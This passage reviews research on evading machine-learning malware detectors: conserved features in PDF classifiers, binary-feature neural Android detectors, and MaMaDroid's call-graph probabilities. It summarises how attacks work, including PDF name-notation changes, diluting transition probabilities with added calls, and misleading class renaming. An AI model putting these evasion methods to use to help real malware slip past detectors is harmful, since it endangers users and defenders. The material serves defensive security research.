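| In feature space, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% | 100% |

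Holding the conserved features fixed during retraining made both structural detectors more robust and reduced the loss of performance on clean data. Ordinary feature-space retraining kept Hidost's AUC above 99%, but its detection rate fell considerably at false positive rates below 1%. With the conserved features fixed, its AUC was about 99.8%. Binary PDFRate could not become any more robust to EvadeML, but it still performed better on clean data when the conserved features were fixed than after ordinary feature-space retraining.

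The last row of the table, where only the JavaScript features were fixed, is harder to interpret. An expert would probably choose these as the conserved features. For SL2013, fixing them worked better than fixing the full sandbox-derived list, but for Hidost it worked worse than fixing nothing. Tong and colleagues reasonably take the Hidost result as evidence that the automatic procedure can beat an expert's choice, but the SL2013 result is evidence for the opposite. One possible reason is the value of β. If the full list contains paths that EvadeML can change, the training never covers those changes. This would explain SL2013's 87% but not why Hidost did so badly with only the JavaScript features fixed.

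The conserved-feature method does not apply to the real-valued version of PDFRate, but ordinary feature-space retraining was enough to raise that version's robustness rate from 2% to 100%. The retraining lowered its AUC to slightly below 99%.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Detectors retrained with EvadeML have an obvious advantage when tested against EvadeML, but those retrained with conserved features fixed did better against other attacks. MalGAN defeated most of the detectors retrained with EvadeML but never evaded the others. However, those detectors may have had an advantage too, because MalGAN alters the feature list directly, as did the attack used to retrain them.

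Reverse Mimicry, which hides a malicious script in a benign PDF, is a more independent test. Tong and colleagues took 500 such files from earlier work by Maiorca and colleagues and kept the 376 that behaved maliciously in their sandbox. Tong and colleagues reported the following robustness rates in their conference presentation:

| Retraining | Hidost | Binary PDFRate | Real-valued PDFRate |
|---|---|---|---|
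| With EvadeML | 28% | 97% (original detector) | 32% |
| In feature space, nothing fixed | 47% | 98% | 100% |
| In feature space, conserved features fixed | 97% | 100% | Does not apply |

The attack succeeded more often against detectors that used only conserved features. The retrained Hidost was nearly 20% more robust than the conserved-only version. When the script is under a path that neither SL2013 nor Hidost includes, the conserved features that should reveal it are 0.

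The retrained Hidost caught 97% of these files even though its features for scripts could miss the malicious part, and the reason is less clear. Retraining may have made the detector flag anything that doesn't closely match the benign files it trained on. Each round adds samples that are labelled as malicious but consist mostly of benign content, and a file built from a benign document resembles them. If so, the detector should also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar benign PDFs.

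The 97% may also be too high an estimate of the protection. Chen and colleagues note that the attack behind these files injects the same JavaScript code into different benign documents. Their own version of the attack used many different malicious payloads and produced 250 working files. Their undefended neural network detected none of them, and the best of their specially trained models detected 50.8%. They did not test the detectors that use conserved features, but their results suggest that varied payloads make the attack harder to resist.

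### When the feature extractor makes a mistake

Tong and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat PDFRate's conserved features. The PDF standard allows the same name to be written in more than one notation, and PDF readers treat these notations as equivalent. The software that computed PDFRate's features recognised only the usual one. An attacker can therefore hide the names that the detector counts by changing their notation, without affecting the malware's behaviour or needing any knowledge of the classifier.

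The robustness rate of the PDFRate detector that used only conserved features fell from 100% to 0%. The real-valued detector retrained with EvadeML caught 30% of the files, and the binary detector retrained with conserved features held fixed caught 98%. Both versions of PDFRate caught all the files after ordinary feature-space retraining.

This failure shows a gap between an object that malware needs and a feature that an attacker can't change. The sandbox establishes that deleting or replacing the object breaks the malware. A feature records something else, namely whether the extraction software found the object. For a conserved feature i to protect a detector that relies on it, the feature mapping has to satisfy

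φ_i(z′) = φ_i(z) for every working variant z′ of the malware z

Testing only two kinds of edit can't show that every possible working variant of the malware must keep a feature. An attacker who finds a third kind, such as a change of notation, can make the detector record the feature as absent while the object is still in the file.

Fixing the software to read both notations would stop this attack, but extraction fails in other ways too. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* compares parsers, the programs that read a file's structure, on about 65,000 PDFs. Poppler, which Hidost uses, failed on 632 of them. Pdfrw, which Tong and colleagues used in modified form for their sandbox procedure, failed on 4,640. These failures matter even though they are a small share of the total, because malicious PDFs are often malformed to exploit flaws in PDF readers.

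The retrained detector's 98% may also overstate its robustness, because Tong and colleagues aimed the attack at the conserved-only detector. An attack adapted to the retrained detector could hide the script's names and add benign content chosen to lower the score.

A conserved feature can also fail when the extractor works perfectly, because the definition considers changing that feature alone, while an attacker can change several together. For example, a script can start from `/OpenAction` or from `/Names/JavaScript`, and deleting either path may break a file that uses it. Moving the script from one path to the other changes both features and can leave the malware working. Chen and colleagues combined moves of this kind with deletions to attack a monotone PDF detector, and evaded it on every file with at most about ten feature changes, and on some files with only one. Retraining with all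 conserved features fixed never produces a sample with a moved script, since each of those features has to keep its original value.

### A later test of the retrained Hidost

The 2025 study *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* tested the Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had released, which had been retrained with its seven conserved features fixed. On the Contagio files, the model had an AUC of 0.9984, in line with the original result. But it flagged 4.96% of benign files at the threshold it used, because AUC can be high even when the threshold is badly placed. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but attackers would not have to lower a file's score as much to evade detection.

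The same study tested the model on a newer collection of 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign PDFs. It still caught 97.31% of the malware, but it flagged 12.59% of the benign files, or roughly 3,000 documents. Some of these false positives come from changes in how people make PDFs. The false positive rate of the study's own detector, which uses a language model, also rose from 0.07% to 4.77% between the same two collections. The rest are consistent with a detector that has become too quick to flag unfamiliar documents. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* attributes the high rate to a training method that overemphasizes catching altered malware.

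The model's robustness also looked weaker. It caught a little over half of the newly made Reverse Mimicry files, compared with 97% in 2019. Its robustness rates were 94% and 71% against two feature-space attacks that could flip any of Hidost's features, including the conserved ones. Some of the feature lists that evaded detection may therefore not correspond to working malware. The Reverse Mimicry result doesn't have this problem, because a sandbox confirmed that the files still worked.

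Chen and colleagues' defence had similar drawbacks. It trains a neural network on Hidost's features so that the network can be mathematically proved robust to specified changes, such as inserting any content into one branch of the document. In the 2025 test, their most robust model flagged about 25% of the newer benign files, twice as many as the Hidost model with conserved features.

### How far the idea extends

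The experiments cover one file format and one kind of defence. Tong and colleagues chose iterative retraining because it was the only method that could handle all their detectors, and they note that methods designed for a particular classifier might do better. They define conserved features only for binary values. Fixing a count would rule out changes that a real attacker can make, because malware that needs at least one script may work equally well with three. They suggest that web links in spam and certain database commands in attacks on websites could serve as conserved features, but did not test either. For Windows programs, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses 40 features designed with evasion in mind.

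Researchers disagree about whether to restrict the attack during training. *PAD* (2023) drops the constraints that link dependent features and argues that a detector able to withstand the strongest unrestricted attack will also withstand any weaker, realistic one. Dropping them lowers accuracy on ordinary files. The argument is sound if training produces a detector that withstands the strongest attack, but iterative retraining adds only the altered samples that the search finds. In the experiments with SL2013 and Hidost, unrestricted training gave less protection against EvadeML than training with the conserved features fixed.

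*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) instead recommends training on every change that an attacker can make to real files, and on no others, and warns that training on unrealistic samples can even make a detector easier to evade. Fixing conserved features meets only part of this standard, because it excludes some impossible changes without ensuring that the search covers the possible ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), feature-space training failed to protect a malware detector from AIMED, a problem-space attack, even with domain constraints and four times the attack budget. The feature-space attacks changed either a few features or almost all of them, while AIMED produced files that stayed close to the originals but differed from them in ways the training had not covered.

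## Neural networks trained on binary features

Many neural detectors of Android malware take binary features as input, and attacks on them show that binary features alone offer little protection. In 2016, an attack that could add up to 20 features but remove none made a typical network miss nearly two thirds of the malware it had previously detected. In a 2025 test on an undefended network, half of the successful attacks needed at most four changes. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a change to a binary feature, which may have helped binary PDFRate, but a detector with thousands of features leaves many other changes available.

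### An attack that only adds features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues knew of no public detector that applied a neural network to static features, so they trained their own. They used the DREBIN data, with 129,013 apps and all 545,333 binary features, and varied the size of the network and the share of malware in each training batch.

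Their attacker had full knowledge of the network but could only add entries to an app's manifest. A new entry takes one line and doesn't interfere with the code, so Grosse and colleagues assumed that the malware would still work. The limit of 20 additions is modest, since malicious apps in the data have 62 features on average. These are three of the 35 networks they attacked:

| Neurons in each layer | Malware in training batches | Benign apps flagged before the attack | Robustness rate | Average features added |
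|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 5.1% | 16% | 11.5 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 3.2% | 36% | 14.8 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 5.8% | 65% | 17.8 |

Grosse and colleagues found no rule connecting a network's size to its robustness. Robustness also varied a lot with how the networks were trained. The smallest network had a robustness rate of 44% when malware made up 40% of each training batch, and 16% when it made up half.

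They then tried to defend the network by shortening the feature list. One version kept only the 233,727 features that come from the manifest, and the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. This is probably because the discarded features came from the code, which this attacker could not change, so the network had to rely entirely on features that the attacker could add. Most of the other simple cuts also made evasion easier. Retraining on samples modified by the attack helped most networks, though the benefit depended on the settings.

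The experiment did not include networks trained on counts, so it can't show whether binary values made evasion any harder, but it does show that they were not enough to prevent it. The success rates may overstate the threat to a deployed detector. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that a defender can filter out features added to the manifest before they reach the classifier.

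### One changed feature in the McAfee study

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), Huang, Verma and their colleagues at the security company McAfee tested a proprietary neural network trained on millions of samples. It used 491 features, each recording how often a Windows program made a particular API call (a request to the operating system). The detector scaled these counts to values between 0 and 1, so its features were not binary. The attacker could add calls but not remove any.

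| What the attacker knew | Features changed | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12 | 9.9% |
| The features and their scaling, but not the model | 2 | 14.7% |
| Which API calls the detector used, but not how it encoded them | Not stated | 69.5% |

In another part of the study, the detector missed about 12% of unaltered malware, so the attack probably didn't cause every miss in the table.

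Binary features appear only in the last row, where the attacker did not know how the detector encoded the calls and so trained a substitute network on binary features. Most of the resulting samples failed to evade the real detector, but an attacker who learned the true encoding would be in the situation shown in the second row.

In a live test by Huang and colleagues, a security researcher added a single API call to the source code of one malicious program. Adding it once lowered the detector's confidence that the program was malware from 98.43% to 88.88%, and adding it eight times lowered the confidence to 0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing one bit of the feature list can be enough to evade the detector, but their test supports only the weaker claim that changing one feature can be enough when the added call is repeated. A binary feature would have had the same value after one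 call as after eight, although a network trained on binary features might have given the first call more weight.

Huang and colleagues also tested a change of representation as a defence. They used principal component analysis, which replaces features with a smaller number of weighted combinations of them, to reduce the 491 features to 19 values. Detection of attacked samples rose from 30.4% to 91.3%, but the detector then flagged about a third of clean files. Adversarial training did better. It caught 93.1% of the attacked samples and flagged only 0.5% of clean files. The attacked samples came from the earlier experiments, so neither defence faced an adaptive attack.

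### Binarisation inside a larger defence

*Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed converting counts to binary values to limit what an attacker can do. The rule sets feature i to 0 if its value is below a threshold Θ_i and to 1 otherwise, and the paper suggests using the feature's median as the threshold. In malware data, most features are absent from most files, so their median is 0. The rule as stated would then set these features to 1 in every file, including files that lack them.

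Binarisation was one of several parts of the defence. Another was a denoising autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to repair damaged feature lists. The encoder turns a damaged list into an internal representation, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original list x from it. Training minimises

‖ae(M(x)) − x‖² + ‖ae(x′) − x‖²

where ae is the encoder followed by the decoder, M(x) is the list with some randomly chosen values flipped, and x′ is an attacked version of the list. The classifier then works from the encoder's output, which should change little when an attacker changes the features.

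The second term is necessary because random changes are much easier to withstand than an attack. Huang and colleagues found that adding API calls at random did not lower their detector's detection rate, whereas adding 12 well-chosen features lowered it to 9.9%.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their outputs. All ten used binarisation and adversarial training, and six also used the autoencoder.

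They entered this system in the AICS'2019 challenge, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised for a workshop on artificial intelligence and cyber security. The data contained 12,536 training files and 3,133 test files, described by 106,428 features that recorded single API calls and sequences of two or three. The organisers had altered some of the test files by methods they did not disclose. Every file was Windows malware, so the challenge did not test whether malware could pass as benign. The task was to sort the files into five classes: viruses, worms, Trojans, packed malware and adware.

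*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) reports that the system won with an accuracy of 76.02%. This may have been only slightly better than guessing, since always choosing the largest class, which made up 69% of the training files, would have scored about 69% if the test files had the same mix. An ordinary network reached 93.2% in cross-validation on the training files, which suggests that the test set was much harder.

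The system combined binarisation with an ensemble, adversarial training and the autoencoder, so the score does not show how much binarisation contributed. Measuring its contribution would require comparing the same ten networks with binary values and with counts. The team also tested the framework on DREBIN's Android data, where it averaged 98.49% accuracy against grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows part of the defence, and 89.14% against white-box attacks. Binarisation cannot explain these results either, because DREBIN's features are already binary.

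The challenge's features also show that an additive attack, which only adds code to a program, can change a feature from 1 to 0. Suppose a program makes call 101 and then call 102, and the attacker inserts call 103 between them. The sequences "101;103" and "103;102" appear, and the feature for "101;102" becomes 0 if that sequence occurred nowhere else.

### Probabilities in place of zeros and ones

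In *DroidEye*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2018) made the opposite change. They started from binary Android features and turned them into continuous probabilities, a technique called count featurisation. In a simple form of the technique, each value becomes the share of training apps with that value that were malicious. Suppose 75% of the apps that request a certain permission are malicious, and 45% of those that don't request it. A 1 then becomes 0.75 and a 0 becomes 0.45. In general, a binary value x becomes

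x̃ = p₀ + x · (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the share of malware among apps that have the feature and p₀ the share among apps that lack it.

This encoding can weaken the gradient, which measures how fast the detector's score changes as each feature rises. White-box attacks often use the gradient to choose which features to change. In the example, requesting the permission moves the input by 0.30 instead of 1, so with the same network weights the gradient would be less than a third as large.

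However, the attacker can still choose from the same combinations of features, because an app either requests the permission or doesn't. For a linear detector, a weight w on the probability is equivalent to a weight of w · (p₁ − p₀) on the original binary feature. Training can increase w to compensate for the factor p₁ − p₀, so any lasting protection has to come from the weights that the detector learns.

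### Why a hidden gradient is not robustness

A detector can have an almost flat gradient at the original file and still be easy to evade. Suppose a network's malware score depends on the number b of benign features that an attacker has added:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(20 · (b − 2.5)))

At b = 0 the score is almost exactly 1 and the slope is smaller than 10⁻²⁰, so the gradient gives an attacker no useful guidance. After two additions the score is still above 0.999, but the third brings it below 0.001. An attacker who copies features from a benign app and checks the verdict after each one will discover that three are enough, without using the gradient.

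Li and colleagues derived a bound that makes clear what robustness requires. If an attacker can change up to ε binary features, the bound becomes

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε · G

Here L is the detector's loss, which rises as its answer gets worse, and G is the steepest slope of L with respect to any one feature, at any point the attacker can reach. A defence that reduces the slope only near the original file does not reduce G. Even a small G gives limited protection against malware, because ε has no fixed upper limit.

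Attackers can also get a gradient from another model. In the McAfee study, the attacker who didn't know the model used the gradients of a substitute network and still reduced the real detector's detection rate to 14.7%. If a gradient-based attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the gradient may have pointed in the wrong direction. An evaluation has to include other kinds of attack to tell which.

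### How rounding made defences look stronger

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) examines in detail a further problem with tests on binary features. Many gradient-based attacks come from image recognition, where a pixel can change slightly. Applied to an app, they may give a permission a value of 0.4, where only 0 and 1 are valid. Testers then have to round the values, usually with a cut-off at 0.5 or by a random draw in which 0.4 has a 40% chance of becoming 1.

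Rounding feature values to 0 or 1 can make an attack fail when it could have succeeded. Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 1.00, and a malicious app scores 1.50. The app lacks five benign features, each with a weight of −0.30. The attack raises all five from 0 to 0.4, which would lower the score to 0.90. Rounding with a cut-off at 0.5 sets them all back to 0, so the score returns to 1.50 and the tester records a failure. Adding any two of the features in full would have lowered the score to 0.90. Random rounding, which sets each feature to 1 with probability 0.4, would add fewer than two features about a third of the time, and the attack would still fail.

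Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed a conversion that gives priority to the changes that matter most. They then compared it with the two older methods, using the same gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner:

| Network | Attack success with the better older rounding | Attack success with the new rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.45% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.10% | 68.36% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.18% | 65.37% |
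| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% |

AT-rFGSM uses adversarial training with one type of attack, and AT-MaxMA uses it with a mixture. PAD-SMA, the detector from the 2023 *PAD* study, combines adversarial training with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. The networks were the same in both columns, so the older rounding had made even an undefended network seem to withstand half of the attacks.

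### Which defences fell, and after how many changes

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built σ-binary, a white-box attack designed for binary inputs. They tested it on eight networks trained on the 10,000 most frequent DREBIN features, after leaving out features that are easy to change, such as package names. The dataset contained 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018. The attacker knew about any second model that checked for tampering.

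| Network | Success with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Benign apps flagged without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| Four networks with a second model but no adversarial training | 91–97% | 100% | 100% | 4–11% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

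Adversarial training clearly helped when the attacker could change only a few features. AT-MaxMA had a robustness rate of about 77% against attacks limited to ten changes, compared with 5% for the undefended network. But it flagged three times as many benign apps as the undefended network did. When the number of changes was unlimited, the attack evaded every network at least 94% of the time. All eight networks used the same binary features, so the differences between them come from training and from the added models.

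The largest revision of an earlier claim was for PAD-SMA. Its designers had reported that 15 gradient-based attacks, with no limit on the number of changes, succeeded less than 17% of the time. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, σ-binary succeeded 3.32% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second model and 94.56% of the time when the attacker did.

The tests also included Mimicry, an attack that makes malware resemble benign samples without using gradients. Against AT-MaxMA, Mimicry succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 33% for one gradient-based attack. Testing with only that gradient-based attack would have made the detector seem far more robust than it was. The tests did not include DroidEye's encoding, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

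These are all feature-space attacks, so their success rates don't measure how often an attacker could evade the networks with working apps. The rates do show that many combinations of binary features can evade a neural network.

### Long, sparse lists and short, dense ones

Bostani and colleagues studied how the structure of a binary feature list affects adversarial training. They compared 10,000 of DREBIN's sparse features with RAMDA, a denser list of 379 features. They trained more than 1,000 models of three types: linear detectors, decision trees and deep neural networks.

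They tested the models with two problem-space attacks. PK-Greedy is the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues in which the attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid requires only the ability to query it. To compare models that started from different levels of robustness, Bostani and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement each had achieved:

relative gain = 100 · (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v)

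R_v is the robustness rate after ordinary training and R_h is the rate after adversarial training, both as percentages. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a relative gain of 50, because it closes half of the gap to 100%.

Adversarial training often worked better on the short, dense RAMDA list than on the DREBIN list. Bostani and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on each list with JSMA, the feature-space attack that Grosse and colleagues had adapted, and allowed the attack a different number of changes for each network. Against PK-Greedy, 17 of the RAMDA networks had a relative gain above 50, compared with 12 of the DREBIN networks.

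Training against one attack also protected better against another with RAMDA's features than with DREBIN's. A linear detector trained on EvadeDroid samples reached 31.7% robustness against PK-Greedy with RAMDA's features but only 0.5% with DREBIN's. A neural network using DREBIN's features and trained on PK-Greedy samples reached 63.6% against PK-Greedy but 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When the same network was trained on JSMA samples instead, it reached 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid, even though JSMA's samples need not correspond to real apps.

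Bostani and colleagues say the short list works better because training can cover more of the feature space. There are about 63 billion ways to flip five of 379 features, and about 13 million times as many ways to flip five of 10,000. Training covers only a tiny fraction of the combinations in either case, but it leaves far fewer uncovered in the smaller space.

This doesn't contradict Grosse and colleagues' finding that shorter feature lists made evasion easier. They shortened the list without adversarial training, and their worst result came from keeping only the features the attacker could add. Bostani and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from adversarial training, and that gain also depends on which features are on the list.

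RAMDA's short feature list made the detectors less accurate on unaltered apps. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one of the two datasets, switching from DREBIN's features to RAMDA's lowered this score from 88.9% to 82.8% for the neural network and from 86.1% to 71.3% for the linear detector. Adversarial training with PGD, a stronger feature-space attack, further lowered the linear detector's score with RAMDA's features, to about 52%, but hardly affected the neural network's.

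The comparison can't isolate the effect of density, because the two feature lists also differ in length and in what they measure. A limit of 50 changes covers 13% of RAMDA's features but only 0.5% of DREBIN's. Individual results were also unstable. A decision tree's robustness rate against PK-Greedy was 58.1% with 50 changes allowed in training and testing, 18.8% with 55, and 49.2% with 60. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds instead of averaging over repeated runs, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

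The more robust models did not consistently have smoother decision boundaries. Robustness depended more on whether the models had been trained on samples altered in the same features that the attacker later changed.

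## Android calls grouped by package or family

An Android app does much of its work by calling functions that Android and its libraries provide. DREBIN records whether an app calls certain functions. The detector introduced in *MaMaDroid* (2016) also uses the order of the calls, and it replaces each call with the name of a larger group, either its package or its family. Grouping the calls made the detector less sensitive to new versions of Android but gave little protection against evasion. In 2018, an attack that only added calls cut the detection rate from 96% to 1%.

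### From a call graph to probabilities

In an extended version of the paper, also called *MaMaDroid*, Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017) describe how the detector works. Without running the app, the detector builds a call graph, which has a node for each function and an arrow from that function to every function it may call. Starting from each function that no other function calls, it then follows the arrows to produce sequences of calls.

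The next step is abstraction, in which MaMaDroid can replace a function's name with the name of its class, package or family. For example, the function that sends a text message belongs to the class `android.telephony.SmsManager`, the package `android.telephony` and the family `android`. MaMaDroid uses the label "self-defined" for functions that the app's developer wrote, or "obfuscated" if their names are too scrambled to interpret.

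| Grouping | Groups | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 11 | 121 |
| Package | 340 | 115,600 |
| Class | 5,973 | 35,676,729 |

Without grouping, the list would be unmanageable, because the 44,000 apps in the study contained more than 10 million different calls.

Finally, MaMaDroid treats each group as a state in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If O_jk is the number of times that a call in group k directly follows one in group j, the probability of moving from j to k is

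P_jk = O_jk ÷ (sum of O_ji over all groups i)

These probabilities are the features. The probabilities of leaving any one group add up to 1.

### What its designers claimed

The 2016 abstract claims resilience only to changes in the Android API, the functions Android offers to apps. New versions of Android often add functions but seldom add packages, so most new functions fall into groups that the detector already has. Onwuzurike and colleagues tested this by training MaMaDroid on older apps and running it on newer ones. Its F1 score averaged 86% when the malware was one year newer than the training data and 75% when two years newer. DroidAPIMiner, which uses the frequency of individual calls, scored 46% and 42%.

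Most of this durability seems to come from the grouping. A variant that used the frequency of grouped calls, without transition probabilities, scored 81% after one year and 76% after two. All these scores may overstate performance in practice, since malware made up at least half of nearly every test set and is much rarer among real apps.

None of these experiments tested malware altered to evade MaMaDroid. Onwuzurike and colleagues expected useless extra calls to have little effect, because the probabilities depend on all the calls in the app. But they conceded that an attacker might evade detection by adding enough calls to imitate a benign app, and left this for future work.

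### How added calls lower a probability

A hypothetical app has three groups: self-defined, `android` and `java`. Its self-defined functions make ten calls, and an attacker adds ten more, all to harmless `java` functions.

| Transition from self-defined code | Original calls | Original probability | Calls after additions | Probability after additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To `android` | 6 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.30 |
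| To `java` | 2 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| To self-defined | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |

Suppose a detector flags any app whose probability of moving from self-defined code to `android` is at least 0.50. The original app is above that threshold and the altered one is below it, even though a count of calls to `android` would still be 6 and a binary feature would still be 1. Added calls can lower a probability because they increase the total that MaMaDroid divides by. A byte histogram that records each byte value's share of a file has the same weakness.

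In general, if a group has N outgoing calls and the attacker adds m calls to other destinations, a probability P falls to

P · N ÷ (N + m)

In the example, adding three calls would have been enough, since 6 ÷ 13 is about 0.46. With 10,000 original calls in the same proportions, the attacker would need to add just over 2,000. Onwuzurike and colleagues were right that a few extra calls hardly affect a large app, but an attacker who can add calls automatically has little reason to add only a few.

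### The Android HIV attack

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, tested MaMaDroid with 1,000 malicious apps. They trained it on the rest of a collection of 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012 and 5,879 benign apps. Their attacker could add calls but not remove any, and always knew the feature set. In some scenarios the attacker also had the training data, could query the detector, or both. When the attacker could not query the detector, it used a substitute neural network to judge whether a change had worked.

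The table gives detection rates with calls grouped by family. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an app according to the most similar apps in its training data. Chen and colleagues adapted two attacks, JSMA and the one by Carlini and Wagner, and the table gives the detection rate against whichever evaded the classifier more often.

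| Classifier | Before the attack | Attacker knew only the features | Attacker also had the training data and could query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 38% | 1% |
| Support vector machine | 94% | 25% | 1% |
| One nearest neighbour | 92% | 39% | 15% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89% | 42% | 14% |

The two attacks depended on different kinds of knowledge. Against the support vector machine, the Carlini and Wagner attack evaded detection for 10% of the malware when the attacker knew only the features, and for 99% when the attacker could also query the detector. Queries made almost no difference to JSMA, but access to the training data raised its success rate from 75% to 96%.

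Part of this success came from a flaw in how MaMaDroid assigned names to groups. If the attacker gave new code a name that looked like part of Android, MaMaDroid would count it in the `android` family. This let the attacker add transitions between any two groups. Onwuzurike and colleagues write that they prevent this by first checking calls against a list of genuine classes. Chen and colleagues, who built their target from MaMaDroid's published code, report that it had no such filter.

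Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every added call had to start in the app's own code, as it would if the filter worked. Such calls can change only 22 of the 121 family features, the probabilities of leaving the self-defined and obfuscated groups. They ran the attack with two settings, one that stopped as soon as the attack seemed to work and one that aimed for a more confident "benign" verdict.

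| Classifier | Detection rate, first setting | Average calls added | Detection rate, second setting | Average calls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% | 50 | 41% | 2,021 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 30 | 36% | 281 |
| One nearest neighbour | 71% | 24 | 47% | 671 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 72% | 25 | 55% | 824 |

The restriction gave real protection against an attacker who added only a few dozen calls. Even with thousands of additions, the random forest caught 41% of the malware, compared with 1% when the attacker could add any transition. This fits the conclusion in Li and colleagues' survey that the success of practical attacks depends largely on how freely the attacker can change the file.

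Chen and colleagues checked that every altered app could be installed and launched, and assumed that the added calls had not affected what it did. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are too weak, because malicious code often runs in the background and can fail without visible signs. They still expect most apps altered by Android HIV to keep working, because the attack makes small, targeted changes.

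### Whether grouping raised the cost

Chen and colleagues also attacked the version of MaMaDroid that groups calls by package, and succeeded more often than with the family version. When the attacker had the most knowledge, JSMA let 100% of the malware evade the random forest, compared with 89% in family mode. But it had to add far more calls, an average of 814 per app instead of 35. Chen and colleagues conclude that the finer grouping resists their attack better.

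That conclusion holds only if adding calls is difficult, but they describe it as trivial once automated. The two averages also come from attacks with different success rates, so part of the gap may come from harder-to-disguise apps on which the attack failed in family mode.

The number is probably higher for packages because the evidence is spread over many more features, and the attacker has to change a lot of them to alter the verdict. This is not obvious from the formula, since splitting the same calls among 340 groups leaves fewer in each, so a single added call changes a probability by more.

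For comparison, Chen and colleagues used the same 1,000 apps to attack DREBIN, which does not group its features. An attacker with the most knowledge reduced DREBIN's detection rate from 97% to 1% by adding an average of 3.5 features. Against MaMaDroid in family mode, JSMA added an average of 23 calls to evade the random forest but only two to evade the support vector machine, the type of classifier that DREBIN uses. When the attacker knew only the features, 60% of the malware evaded DREBIN and 62% evaded MaMaDroid's random forest.

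These results give little reason to think that coarse groups made evasion harder. The groups mainly changed which additions worked. To change a DREBIN feature, an attacker has to add that particular string, but any harmless call in the right family will change a MaMaDroid probability, so grouping gave the attacker more calls to choose from. Limiting where new calls could start did make evasion harder, and a detector could apply that limit with any grouping.

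A later attack supports the view that changing the level of detail is not enough to prevent evasion. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) presents BagAmmo, which adds calls that never execute. The attacker has incomplete information about the target's features. BagAmmo's average success rate was above 99.9% across 32 target systems, including versions of MaMaDroid with three levels of grouping.

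### Attacks that restructure the app

In *MaMaDroid 2.0*, Berger, Mariconti and colleagues (2022) attacked MaMaDroid without adding any calls. They moved and renamed parts of the app's own code so that MaMaDroid assigned those parts to a different family. They tested six classifiers in family mode, using about 6,000 malicious apps from the DREBIN collection and 73,000 benign apps from Google Play.

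Even before the attacks, the random forest's detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points as Berger and colleagues increased the number of benign apps in training from a tenth of the collection to all of it. The nearest-neighbour classifiers ended up detecting almost nothing. The exception was a single decision tree, whose detection rate stayed at about 90%.

They tested three versions of the attack:

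- In the first, the attacker knew the feature set and chose the new family at random. The random forest's detection rate fell by about 40 points, and the decision tree's fell below 50%.
- In the second, the attacker also knew the training data and chose a family typical of benign apps. The random forest then caught almost no malware in most tests, and the decision tree lost a further 20 to 30 points.
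- In the third, the attacker knew only the feature set and chose the family that was least common in the malware itself. All the tree-based classifiers caught less than 10% in most tests.

The third result is notable because the attacker needed no data from the defender. The performance of the nearest-neighbour classifiers hardly changed under any of the attacks, but this is weak evidence of robustness because these classifiers caught little malware even without an attack.

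Like the unrestricted version of Android HIV, these attacks depend on MaMaDroid accepting misleading names. A reliable check against a list of genuine Android classes should block them, since the moved code would still count as self-defined.

Other attacks change the call graph in ways that such a check would not prevent. HRAT, a white-box attack from 2021, can restructure the graph as well as add to it (reviewed in *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning*, Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023). Scano and colleagues examined HRAT's code and found that some of its changes can stop the app from building.

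Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, has white-box and black-box versions and can both add calls and hide existing ones from static analysis. They compared records of what each app did before and after the changes, which is a much stricter test than checking that it launches. They report that DroidBreaker evaded four detectors with different feature representations at high rates and with few queries. The altered apps also triggered about half as many detections from the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. An attacker who can hide calls can lower a transition probability directly, without adding other calls to dilute it.

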